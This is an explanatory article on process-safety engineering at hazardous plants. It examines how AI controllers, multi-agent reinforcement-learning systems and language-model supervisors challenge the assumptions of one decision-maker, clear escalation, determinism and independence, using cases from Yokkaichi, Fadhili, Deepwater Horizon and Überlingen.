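# Safety engineering assumptions in industrial plants under AI: one decision-maker, clear escalation, determinism and the effect of multi-agent systems

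## How hazardous plants are kept safe

Process safety is the branch of engineering that deals with fires, explosions and toxic releases at plants such as refineries, chemical works and fuel terminals. Engineers first try to reduce the danger through design, for example by holding less of the dangerous material, choosing a milder reaction or building a stronger vessel. For the danger that remains, they add safeguards that act one after another as conditions get worse. Some are instruments and computers, one is usually a person in a control room, and some are mechanical devices.

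The methods for designing and rating such safeguards were developed for automation that follows fixed rules. They assume that each piece of equipment has one recognised source of commands, that problems are escalated through a known chain to a person or an automatic shutdown, and that safety equipment behaves the same way every time. AI systems that adjust valves or advise operators may not meet these assumptions, and how much that matters depends on what the methods use each assumption for.

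### An example reactor

This example uses an invented reactor with illustrative numbers. The reactor runs an exothermic (heat-releasing) reaction at 150 °C. Feed flows in continuously and reacts soon after it enters, while cooling water in a jacket around the vessel carries the heat away. If the cooling fails, the temperature rises by 0.5 °C a minute. A high-temperature alarm sounds at 160 °C, and an automatic shutdown (a trip) closes the feed valve at 170 °C. A spring-loaded relief valve vents the vessel at the pressure its contents reach at 190 °C.

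After a loss of cooling, the alarm sounds at 20 minutes, the trip acts at 40, and the relief valve opens at 80 if the earlier measures have failed. The operator has 20 minutes between the alarm and the trip.

A real reactor would heat up faster as its temperature rose, leaving less time to respond. *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway*, a leaflet from the British safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives a rule of thumb that the rate of reaction doubles with every 10 °C rise. Suppose the example reactor started at 0.5 °C a minute and then followed that rule, with no shortage of reactants to slow it. It would pass 160 °C after about 14 minutes, 170 °C after 22 and 190 °C after 27. The operator's 20 minutes would shrink to about 7, and the 40 minutes between trip and relief valve to about 5. This happens because heat production grows exponentially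 with temperature while heat removal grows only in a straight line, as a bulletin on runaway reactions from MAHB, the European Commission's bureau for major accident hazards, explains. Past some point, the cooling can't remove heat as fast as the reaction produces it.

This happened at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, in December 2007. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2009) attributed the explosion to a runaway reaction, probably caused by an inadequate cooling system, and found that the company had not recognised the hazard. According to a timeline from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), the process operator had a colleague phone the owners about a cooling problem at 1:23 p.m. The reactor burst at 1:33, killing one of the owners, the process operator and two other workers. The constant rate of 0.5 °C a minute simplifies the calculation, and the 20 minutes should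 not be taken as typical.

### The layers, from the inside out

The basic control system is the layer nearest to the reaction. It is the ordinary automation that keeps a plant at its operating targets. A thermometer in the reactor sends a reading to a controller, which compares it with the setpoint, or target, of 150 °C and opens or closes the cooling-water valve. That is one control loop, and a large plant has hundreds. On most days the loops are the only layer that acts. They are also a common source of accidents, because a valve that sticks shut or a thermometer that reads low will remove the cooling.

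The next layer is the alarm and the operator. At 160 °C a horn sounds and a message appears on a screen. The operator has to notice it, work out what is wrong and respond, for example by starting a standby pump or shutting the feed by hand. HSE's technical guidance on control systems does not normally class alarms as safety equipment, because they are usually there to prevent the outer layers from having to act. But if a company claims that the alarm and operator together fail less than 1 time in 10, the whole arrangement, including the operator, has to meet the requirements for a safety system.

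The trip at 170 °C belongs to the safety system, the separate instruments and logic that bring a plant to a safe state when it passes a limit. A safe state is a condition in which the equipment can stay without causing harm. This reactor reaches one when its feed valve is closed, because the reaction then uses up what is left in the vessel and dies away. A safety function is one complete action of this kind, from sensor through logic to valve. The reactor's safety function has its own thermometer, logic box and shut-off valve, none of them shared with the cooling loop. HSE distinguishes passive actions like this one, which only isolate equipment or remove power, from active ones such as injecting a chemical that stops the reaction or starting emergency cooling. Active measures depend on pumps, electricity and compressed air, which may also have failed when the measures are needed.

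An interlock is similar to a trip. It is fixed logic that blocks or forces an action whenever a stated condition holds. On the example reactor, an interlock could keep the feed valve closed at start-up until cooling water is flowing, even if the operator or the control system commands it to open. HSE notes that an interlock releases by itself once the condition clears, while a trip should normally stay tripped until a person resets it.

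The last safeguard is the relief valve, which needs no power and contains no software. Its drawback is that it protects the vessel by releasing some of the contents. If it fails too, the vessel ruptures, which is the accident all the safeguards are meant to prevent.

### Functional safety and its two standards

Functional safety is the part of this protection that depends on equipment responding correctly to the signals it receives. IEC (2004), a basic guide from the International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes standards for electrical technology, gives the example of an electric motor that may overheat. A sensor in the windings that cuts the power when they get too hot provides functional safety. Insulation that withstands high temperatures also makes the motor safer, but it is not functional safety because it does not have to respond to anything.

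Every safety function has two requirements, one for what it does and one for how reliably it does it. IEC's guide gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Hazard analysis identifies what can go wrong and how fast, which leads to the first requirement, that when someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the motor loses power and a brake stops the blade within one second. Risk assessment estimates how bad the injury would be and how often people lift the cover, which determines how reliable the function must be.

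The standard behind this scheme is IEC 61508, a general one for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry. It has seven parts and follows a system through its whole life, from the first hazard analysis to decommissioning. IEC 61511 adapts it to the process industries, which is where the example reactor belongs. IEC (2017) describes its purpose as a safety system that a company can confidently trust to achieve or maintain a safe state of the process. (The standards' own term is "safety instrumented system".)

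The second edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010, is still in force. Voting on a third edition of its first part, whose scope now includes a clarification on artificial intelligence, closes on 13 November 2026, according to the project record from IEC (2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. The IEC 61511 pack that IEC (2026) put on sale in February 2026 still contains the 2016 text with its 2017 amendment, despite the pack's new date.

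Safety integrity levels (SILs) divide the reliability of safety functions into four bands. For a function that rarely has to act, the measure is its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
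| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

In an overview of the standard, IEC (2022) gives the example of an accident that would kill one person about once every 10 years. A safety function with a risk reduction of 80, which is SIL 1, reduces that to about once every 800 years but does not make the accident less deadly. The overview also notes that a SIL applies to a whole safety function, a point that sales literature tends to blur. A logic box labelled "SIL 3" does not give a reactor a SIL 3 trip if the shut-off valve is too unreliable.

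### Random and systematic failure

Safety equipment fails in two quite different ways, and the probabilities in the table suit only one of them well.

Random hardware failure comes from wear and decay, as when a valve corrodes or a relay contact burns out. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, although the rate over many valves and many years is fairly steady. A safety function is idle nearly all the time, so such a failure can go unnoticed, and plants run regular proof tests to find it. Suppose that the parts of the reactor's trip, taken together, fail dangerously once in 50 years on average, a rate of 0.02 a year, and that the plant tests the trip every 12 months. A failure then stays hidden for half a year on average, so the chance that the trip is not working on a random day is about 0.02 × 0.5, or 1 in 100, which is at the most reliable end of the SIL 1 range. Testing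 twice as often would halve that chance.

Systematic failure comes from a mistake people have built into the system, such as a wrong specification, a software error, a faulty repair or a poorly planned modification. It has no steady rate. Suppose someone enters the reactor's trip limit as 270 °C instead of 170 °C. The hardware works, so the trip will pass a test against the written limit, but it will fail on every real demand. A second, identical trip with the same limit would fail too. According to IEC's overview, designers in the 1970s worried mainly about random failure, and the SIL concept exists because of systematic failure in complex systems.

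The overview takes its evidence on causes from an HSE study of 34 control-system incidents in chemical plants and machinery. Specification was the primary cause in 44% of them, changes after commissioning in 20%, design and implementation in 15%, operation and maintenance in 15%, and installation and commissioning in 6%. In roughly two thirds of the incidents, then, the primary cause arose before the equipment entered service. The exact shares mean little, because a single incident moves a percentage by three points and incidents that reach a regulator are not a random sample. Specification's large lead over the other causes is harder to attribute to the sample's size or selection.

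The standards address systematic failure through independent reviews, validation, competent staff and control over changes, all with more rigour at higher SILs. This is sensible, but it means that the SIL of a piece of software is mostly a judgement about how people made it. Nobody has measured its failure rate the way they can measure a valve's. Errors in a component that learns its behaviour from data also count as systematic failures, because they don't come from wear.

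### One calculation

To decide whether a plant has enough protection, engineers in the process industries commonly use layers-of-protection analysis. As Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, tells its history, a US industry body, the Center for Chemical Process Safety, developed it in the 1990s with Dow and other companies. The method starts from one cause, estimates how often it occurs, and multiplies by the probability that each safeguard in turn fails to stop it. A safeguard that earns credit in this way is a protection layer. For the example reactor:

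| Step | Figure | Frequency after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling control fails | 0.1 a year | once in 10 years |
| Operator misses the alarm | 0.1 | once in 100 years |
| Trip fails | 0.01 | once in 10,000 years |
| Relief valve fails | 0.01 | once in 1,000,000 years |

The calculated frequency of a rupture is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or 1 in a million a year. The company's target is 1 in 100,000 a year, so the reactor meets it by a factor of ten. Without the trip, the frequency would be 1 in 10,000 a year, ten times the target. Dividing the target by that figure shows that the trip can fail at most 1 time in 10, and the existing trip fails 1 time in 100.

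The inputs are conventions more than measurements. For a control system that is not safety equipment, HSE allows a company to claim a failure rate no lower than one in 100,000 hours. That is 0.088 failures in a year of 8,760 hours, which engineers round to 0.1. In *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA*, Beedle (2020) points out that at this rate a site with 200 control loops would have a dangerous failure every couple of weeks. In his experience, the figure is at the high end of what happens in plants. A company still can't claim 0.01 without building and testing its ordinary control system to safety-system standards.

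The 1 in 10 chance that the operator fails is HSE's typical figure for a well-designed system, and exceptional care might reduce it to 1 in 100 at best. The 1 in 10 figure assumes decent conditions. In *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method*, Frederickson (2002) circulated a draft annex to IEC 61511 that lists a 50% to 100% chance of failure for a person under stress. The same annex lists a 1 in 100 chance of failure for a relief valve, and Beedle gives the same figure for a valve of the right size handling a clean fluid.

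HSE's published limits apply to the total risk that one worker faces from every hazard on the site. They run from 1 in 1,000 a year, which is intolerable, to 1 in a million, which is broadly acceptable. Beedle complains that companies copy these limits straight into calculations about a single accident. He finds single-accident targets between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. On his cost-benefit estimate for an accident that kills one person on site, a company that has reached 1 in 10,000 could still justify spending about £80,000 on further protection. At 1 in 100,000, the example reactor's target, the sum is about £4,000, which buys very little engineering.

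Frederickson's annex works through an accident much like the one in the reactor example above, in which a batch polymerisation reactor loses the cooling water to its condenser. The plant had lost cooling water once in 15 years, which the team rounded to once in 10. Multiplying this rate by the other factors gives 1 in 10 million a year before anyone adds a trip. However, two of the factors of ten behind that figure come from keeping ignition sources and people out of the area. These measures make a burst vessel less likely to kill someone, but they don't prevent the burst. The earlier reactor calculation leaves such factors out.

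Under the annex, a safeguard earns credit only if it cuts the risk at least tenfold and is specific to the hazard, independent of the other layers, dependable and auditable. The temperature control loop counts as a layer when the cooling water fails, because it can shut off the steam that heats the vessel, but not when the loop itself is what failed. The low-flow alarm counts only because it runs through a different controller. The same need for independence is why the example reactor gets no credit for its cooling control. If the 160 °C alarm relied on the thermometer whose fault had started the trouble, the operator's tenfold reduction would be lost too, and the result would be 1 in 100,000 a year, which leaves no margin.

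A hazardous event usually has several possible causes, and their frequencies add up. Chambers demonstrates this with a petrol storage tank of the kind that overflowed and exploded at Buncefield, north of London, in December 2005. He lists five ways to overfill it, including a stuck level gauge, valves lined up to the wrong tank and a mistake about the free space left. Each cause alone would require at most a SIL 1 trip, but their combined frequency is 2.19 in 100,000 a year against a target of 1 in 10 million, so the trip has to be SIL 2. His input values are representative of studies that companies sent to HSE, and he warns against reusing them elsewhere. The example reactor's spare factor of ten leaves room for only ten causes as frequent as the loss of cooling control.

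### Learned components and agents

Three terms for AI systems need defining before the assumptions can be tested. A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that a person wrote, such as a neural network that estimates the reactor's temperature from other readings. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. It may be trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward, or it may run on a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. On the reactor, an agent might move the temperature setpoint up and down to save energy, whereas a learned component that only estimates the temperature issues no commands. A multi-agent system is several agents that act on the same plant or pass messages to one another. For example, one agent might manage cooling water for the whole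 site while another sets the reactor's feed rate, and each can change the conditions that the other is responding to.

### Four assumptions

Each number in the reactor's calculation carries an assumption with it.

The figure of 0.1 failures a year for cooling control counts breakdowns, such as a stuck valve or a drifting thermometer. It doesn't count cases where two working controllers send the cooling valve different commands and the valve ends up in a position that works for neither. Engineers can leave these cases out because they assume one decision-maker, meaning that at any moment each valve, pump or heater takes its commands from one recognised source, and everyone involved knows which source that is.

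The 1 in 10 figure for the operator is based on an assumption of clear escalation. The alarm goes to a particular person who has the authority and time to act, and if that person does nothing, the trip operates automatically. For alarms that count as safety equipment, HSE passes on industry guidance that the operator should have a written response that is "simple, obvious and invariant". The figure would not apply if the alarm went to three people and each thought another was dealing with it.

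The trip's 1 in 100 figure depends on the assumption that working safety equipment is deterministic, meaning that it responds the same way to the same condition every time. Otherwise, last month's successful test at 170 °C would be weak evidence that the trip will work the next time it is needed. IEC's basic guide defines a class of low-complexity systems whose behaviour engineers can work out completely, even when there is a fault. One example is a limit switch that cuts power to a motor through relays. According to the guide, most programmable systems are too complex for anyone to determine every failure mode or test every behaviour.

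The fourth assumption, independence, justifies the multiplication. The chance that the operator and the trip both fail is the chance that the operator fails times the chance that the trip fails *given that the operator has*. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.01 assumes that the trip is equally likely to fail whether or not the operator does. A common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent safeguards together, makes the trip more likely to fail when the operator does, so the true accident rate is higher than the calculated one.

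No single standard lists these four assumptions together. They are idealisations that engineers have built into design rules, alarm procedures, test schedules and calculations, and ordinary plants without AI depart from them. In Chambers's tank example, filling one tank involves a jetty operator, a control room operator, a field operator and a ship's crew who start and stop the pumps. There is one decision-maker only because a written procedure assigns each person's tasks, and two of the five causes Chambers lists are mistakes that people in that chain make before the fuel starts to flow.

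Engineers differ over how strictly to interpret independence. HSE asks for protective systems that are "sufficiently independent" in its guidance. Beedle thinks many analysts are too strict when they give no credit to a second control loop because it shares a computer system with the first. He argues that if the two loops run through separate input and output cards, a fault that disables both and nothing else is extremely unlikely. Chambers (2016) was more cautious in a talk on the method's limits. He noted that the analysis needs independence between all the layers and the control system, which is hard to demonstrate for an operator who both runs the process and responds to its alarms, and he called the method "not well suited to complex systems". The two views differ less than they seem to, because Beedle's argument depends on being able to inspect the hardware and see which parts the two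 loops share. If nobody can trace what two safeguards have in common, his argument doesn't support multiplying their failure probabilities.

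## What AI systems now do in industrial plants

How far an AI system can undermine the four assumptions depends mostly on what it can change. A model that only displays suggestions can't send a valve a conflicting command. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese supplier of plant control systems, sorts AI for plants into three types along these lines, which can serve as a scale of authority.

The lowest grade is advising, where the AI proposes a setpoint and an operator decides whether to enter it. On the example reactor, the AI might suggest running at 148 °C instead of 150 °C to save energy. An AI with authority over setpoints enters the 148 °C itself, and the ordinary temperature loop then works out how far to open the cooling valve. With direct control, the AI sets the valve position itself, for example to 62% open, without a temperature loop in between.

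Plants have long let conventional software change setpoints. This software, called advanced process control, uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond and sends new setpoints to the control loops in real time. A learned component that takes over this job can choose a bad setpoint, but a familiar controller still holds the process at that setpoint from moment to moment. This protection is absent when the learned component controls the equipment directly.

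### Where AI sits on the plant network

Engineers often describe a plant's computers with the Purdue model, which arranges them in levels from the instruments on the equipment up to the company's office network. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) uses this model as its framework. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that run physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the document with eight other agencies, and the nine come from seven countries.

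| Level | What is there | On the example reactor | Uses of AI that the agencies list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Thermometer, cooling valve | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Controller of the cooling loop | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Operator's screens | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operator |
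| 3 | Supervision of the site | Archive of past readings | Models that predict maintenance needs or recommend actions to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Production planning, orders | Language models and agents that improve workflows; analysis of plant data |

The agencies call these uses "established and potential", so the list doesn't show how common each one is. They say predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data that the plant has exported. Most of the uses are advisory. The exceptions are at level 1, and one of them is maintaining a known safe state, which is the trip's job on the example reactor. The agencies also warn that companies should almost certainly not use AI "such as" language models for safety decisions, because it may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. They don't explain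 how the warning applies to a small predictive model in a level 1 controller.

A level describes where software runs, not what it can change. A model on a level 3 server may only draw graphs, while a model in a supplier's cloud, outside the plant's network, may be able to write setpoints to a level 1 controller. The agencies encourage plants to push data outwards, so that the AI has no standing access to the control network, and to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.

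### How common write access is

Some plants let AI send data or commands to their controls. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports on a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Of the AI deployments already in operation, 26% had this write access, usually through the cloud. Another 26% of respondents did not know whether theirs did.

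The 26% is a share of operational deployments, not of all plants. If those deployments all belong to the 37%, with one per organisation, then at most 0.37 × 0.26, or about 10%, of the organisations have an operational AI system that they know can write to the controls. Including every unsure respondent would raise the maximum to about 19%. The real shares are probably lower, because some of the 37% are only running pilots.

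The companies that don't know whether their AI can write to a controller may be the more worrying group. They may believe that a valve has one source of commands when it has two, whereas a company that knows its AI has this access can restrict it or write a procedure for it. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the survey, suggests that companies are unsure because these systems typically combine an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor's equipment, and no single party documents whether the combination can send commands to the plant.

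The percentages need some caution. Neither Help Net Security nor the webcast page for SANS Institute's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026) gives the number of respondents, so the margin of error cannot be calculated. The webcast was sponsored, and one of its two presenters was a marketing director at OPSWAT, a security vendor. Respondents may also have meant different things by "AI". CISA and its partners apply the term even to ladder logic, a notation for fixed rules that plants have used for decades, although their guidance is mainly about machine learning. A respondent with an equally broad definition could have counted ordinary automation as AI.

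A vendor-sponsored survey by Takepoint Research covers the use of AI to defend plants against cyberattack, not to control processes. Nozomi Networks (2026), one of the sponsors, reports that 5.0% of respondents have agentic AI in production for cyber defence and 16.2% are running a pilot or proof of concept. A more relevant finding is that only 11.9% have formally worked out which AI decisions could directly change the physical process, interfere with safety systems or interrupt operation. This fits with the uncertainty in the SANS results, but Nozomi sells plant security products, including monitoring, and has an interest in the finding.

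### A distillation column at Yokkaichi

The most fully described case of an AI directly controlling plant equipment is a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at similar temperatures. JSR owned the plant until April 2022, and ENEOS Materials has owned it since. Nearly all the public information comes from the owners and from Yokogawa, which supplies the AI. Yokogawa also sponsored Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article on a 2026 conference talk by the ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura.

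Before the project, operators adjusted two valves on the column about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. These aims can conflict, and a sudden rain shower that cooled the column could upset both. The plant had tried and failed to automate the valves with its existing controls.

The replacement is Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, a reinforcement-learning algorithm from Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. It learned by trial and error on a simulator of the column. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara institute, quoted by Yokogawa (2023), considers reward design the key step, because engineers build their knowledge of the process into the reward. If they gave saving steam too much weight, for instance, the algorithm could learn to let the level drift.

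Engineers then compared the model's choices with live data and with past operating data, including data from periods when something had gone wrong. They also asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. If the model's behaviour was hard to explain, the engineers went back to training it. For the next six months, the model only proposed valve positions, and operators reviewed them and typed in the ones they accepted. The team then connected the model to the valves through the plant's control system.

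The model therefore moved from the lowest grade of authority to the highest while remaining the same kind of AI. The advisory period was a sensible precaution, but it could not test every move the AI might make. Past data showed only how the column responded to moves the operators had made, and proposals they rejected never reached the real column. Only direct control could test the rest. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators called several times during the first long run to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

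That run lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. According to Sakura, it needed no manual takeover and produced nothing outside specification. The model worked within rule-based limits, and the plant's alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stayed active outside it. Operators could switch it off and return to conventional control. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," Sakura said. In the example reactor, this would be equivalent to the AI taking over part of the basic control system while the trip and relief valve stayed in place.

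ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023, after almost a year of field testing. Yokogawa reports that it coped with a seasonal temperature range of about 40 °C and used 40% less steam than operators adjusting valves by hand. That figure covers only the steam used to maintain the liquid level, and it doesn't show how much a better conventional controller might have saved, if one could have been built. In the later account, staff said that the model keeps the level within 5% of its target and that they would like about 2%.

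Yokogawa's two accounts seem to disagree about whether the model changed after a shutdown. In the earlier account, the company lists as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. According to the later account, a new and more stable version began operating in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. The accounts may refer to different shutdowns. If they refer to the same one, the evidence that the model tolerates changes to the plant is weaker than it looks, because engineers had changed the model too.

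By 2026 the system had been in use for more than four years, without model-related problems according to Sakura. That is a good record for one column, but it can't establish a low failure rate. If the controller failed at random an average of 0.75 times a year, the chance of no failures in four years would be e^(−0.75 × 4), or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, four years without a failure therefore rule out only rates above about 0.75 a year. The example reactor's calculation assumed 0.1 failures a year for its cooling control, and a single installation would need to run for 30 years without a failure to support that figure in the same way.

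A new conventional controller couldn't pass this test on its own either, but engineers have long experience with many similar controllers. The calculation also favors the learned controller because it treats failures as random. A condition missing from the simulator might not occur in four years, but could make the model fail every time it did occur.

When AI takes over a manual job, it can also affect the operator's layer of protection. Yokogawa says ending round-the-clock manual valve adjustment improves safety because tired people make mistakes. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Both effects are plausible. At Yokkaichi, an operator who once adjusted the valves nearly 100 times a day might now go months without touching them.

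### Several agents at one gas plant

One model controls both valves at Yokkaichi, so a single calculation produces both commands. By contrast, Yokogawa (2025) announced in October 2025 that it had put multiple reinforcement-learning agents into service at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, run by the oil and gas company Aramco. The agents use the same algorithm as the Yokkaichi column and directly control the removal of acid gases, mainly hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, from natural gas. A liquid containing chemicals called amines absorbs the gases, and steam then heats the liquid to drive them off so that it can be reused.

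The agents trained on a simulator, and Yokogawa introduced them in three phases, section by section, until they controlled the core of the process. Yokogawa connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions would still apply. In initial results, amine and steam use fell by 10% to 15% and power use by about 5%, though the evaluation was still under way at the time of the announcement. Operators also intervened by hand much less often.

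The announcement leaves out most of what a safety engineer would want to know, including the number of agents, the valves each one controls and how long they had been running. It describes the agents as "coordinated" without explaining how. If each agent has its own valves, every valve still has one source of commands, although one agent's moves may disturb the process another is controlling. If two agents can move the same valve, the plant needs a rule for which one takes priority. The reported savings could have come from either arrangement.

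Very few companies have publicly described a plant where several learned agents have write access, and Fadhili is the clearest example. Others may exist, since companies have little reason to publish their control arrangements. There is not yet a public operating record from which to estimate how often such agents interfere with one another, so claims about multi-agent risk in plants have to rest on engineering arguments, experiments and experience with conventional controllers.

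### Language models as slow supervisors

Neither Yokkaichi nor Fadhili uses a language model to move its valves. Language-model agents that operate equipment are mostly still on laboratory test rigs. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of research on language models in control systems, gives several reasons for caution. The inner loops of a control system may work in milliseconds, while a language model makes decisions seconds or minutes apart. A language model can also give different answers to the same input, and some of those answers will be plausible but wrong.

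The arrangement they favour is a version of authority over setpoints. The language model acts as a slow supervisor that chooses targets and limits, and a fast, conventional or otherwise certified controller keeps the process stable. The last setpoint stays in force until the model chooses a new one, even if the model fails to answer. Delay matters little as long as conditions change slowly. If a model supervising the example reactor took two minutes to read the data and respond after a loss of cooling, the temperature would rise by 1 °C before its answer arrived.

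Wrong answers are harder to deal with. Du and Chan treat the model's setpoint as the ideal setpoint plus an error, δ. If the controller's output changes by at most L for each unit of error, the command to the valve is wrong by at most L × |δ|. For example, if the reactor's controller moves the cooling valve by 2 percentage points for each degree, a setpoint 3 °C too high would leave the valve 6 points too far closed, an error that a well-designed loop should tolerate.

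The argument works only if someone knows how large δ can get. Du and Chan assume a known limit on the probability of an error larger than any given size, but they allow for a heavy tail, so very large errors may be more common than the usual small ones suggest. For example, a model whose setpoints are normally within 3 °C of the ideal might occasionally enter 250 °C instead of 150 °C. The controller would then close the cooling valve completely, and the reactor would depend on its alarm and its trip. Du and Chan present the scheme as a design template, not a theorem, and regard the widespread lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

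## One decision-maker, and what happens when there are several

On the example reactor, the operator, the temperature controller, an energy-saving AI and the safety system could each need to change the flow of feed or cooling water. Control engineers have routine ways to ensure that only one of the four commands each valve at a time.

### How a plant settles who commands a valve

Every control loop has a mode, which determines where its commands come from. In manual mode, the operator sets the valve opening, say 55%, and the controller's calculation has no effect. In automatic mode, the operator enters a temperature setpoint and the controller works out the opening. In cascade mode, the setpoint comes from another controller or program. Only one mode is active at a time, and the operator's screen displays it. An AI with authority over setpoints would normally work through cascade mode, so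 an operator who distrusts it can switch the loop to automatic and enter a setpoint by hand, such as 150 °C.

Modes only help if every command passes through the loop. Suppose the temperature controller writes 60% to the cooling valve every second, and an AI writes 40% half a second after each write. The valve moves too slowly to follow each command, so it hovers around 50%, which neither program chose. Many plant controllers run through their instructions in a repeating cycle, and the last instruction to write to an output sets its value, so the order of the lines in a program can determine which command takes effect, even if nobody intended it to.

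Engineers therefore allow only one writer for each output. Two controllers may both need to set the same valve, for instance if one uses cooling water to hold the temperature and the other maintains a minimum flow to protect the pump. Both then send their requests to a selector, a small piece of fixed logic that is the valve's only writer and passes on the larger request.

The safety system has priority over all of this, and the pipework can enforce that priority. The trip's shut-off valve sits in the feed line, in series with the control system's valve. Feed flows only when both are open, so either system can stop it but neither can keep it flowing alone. Cooling is more awkward because the safe position for its valve is open. With two cooling valves in series, either system could cut off the water, so a safety system that had to guarantee cooling would need a second valve in parallel.

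A supervisor may want to keep the plant running when an operator wants to shut it down. Equipment can't settle that dispute, so the company has to decide beforehand which of them is in charge and when that changes.

### Deepwater Horizon

The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon had a rule of this kind, but the rule divided command according to circumstances. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011), the offshore installation manager was in charge while the rig was attached to a well. The master, or captain, was in charge when the rig was travelling between locations or in an emergency. The investigators attribute this dual command to a "clerical error" by the Marshall Islands, where the owner had registered the rig. The error put the rig in a class that permitted dual command.

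At about 21:50 on 20 April 2010, drilling mud and gas shot up from the well and the gas exploded. Despite the emergency, command did not pass to the master at once. He asked for and received the installation manager's permission to activate the emergency disconnect system, which should have sealed the well and released the rig, cutting off the fuel for the fire. The investigators found that the master hadn't known he had the authority to activate the system himself. Eleven people died, and the well flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days.

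That exchange may not have changed the outcome. By the time the master asked, the subsea supervisor had already tried to disconnect. The control panel appeared to be working, but he determined that the signal had never left it. A master who knew his powers might have given the order sooner, but nobody knows whether the system would have worked then. The U.S. Coast Guard investigators say only that the confusion "may have impacted" the decision, but they still recommended that US regulations clearly designate one person in charge of every such rig in US waters, under both operating and emergency conditions.

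The rule's weak point was that command depended on whether there was an emergency. The rig's crew had to recognise for themselves, in the middle of an explosion, that command had changed, whereas a control loop changes mode when someone presses a button and then shows the new mode on screen. A company could easily create the same problem with an AI by having the agent run the reactor in normal conditions and the operator take over in an upset. It would be safer to define an upset as something measurable, such as a temperature above 160 °C, and have the loop visibly switch mode when that happens.

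### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided near the German town of Überlingen after their crews had received opposite orders. The collision killed all 69 people on a Tupolev flying from Moscow to Barcelona and both pilots of a Boeing cargo aircraft, the only people on board.

Both aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet under the control of a single air traffic controller in Zurich, and both carried TCAS, an automatic collision-avoidance system. When two aircraft get too close, TCAS first warns the crews about the traffic, then advises one to climb and the other to descend. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German air accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs the last 50 seconds.

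| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Controller begins an instruction to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | Crew starts to descend; TCAS advises a climb | TCAS advises a descent, which the crew starts about two seconds later |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the instruction and the crew acknowledges it | Still descending |
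| 21:35:10 | Still descending | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | Still descending | Crew reports the TCAS descent to Zurich |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises a faster climb | Still descending |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

In the Tupolev's cockpit, a pilot with no duties on that flight twice pointed out the advice to climb. The first time, the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the controller's second instruction seemed to confirm this.

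The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, although either source of commands would have prevented the collision by itself. The BFU investigators found that the controller's instruction came too late to keep the prescribed distance between the aircraft, but would still have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. Their report, as quoted in MiGFlug's blog post *Überlingen*, adds that there would also have been no collision if both crews had obeyed TCAS.

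The written rules did not clearly tell the crew whether to follow TCAS or the controller. The description of TCAS in the Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The operator's regulations prohibited manoeuvres contrary to TCAS advice, but had no clear directive for a crew whose controller was ordering one. The investigators concluded that the rules as a whole, from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) down, were incomplete and partly contradictory.

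*Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) describes an earlier near miss that had served as a warning. In January 2001, two airliners with 677 people on board missed each other by 35 feet over Japan after a trainee controller contradicted TCAS. When the DHL and Bashkirskie aircraft collided, US rules already gave TCAS priority, but ICAO's rules did not address the question.

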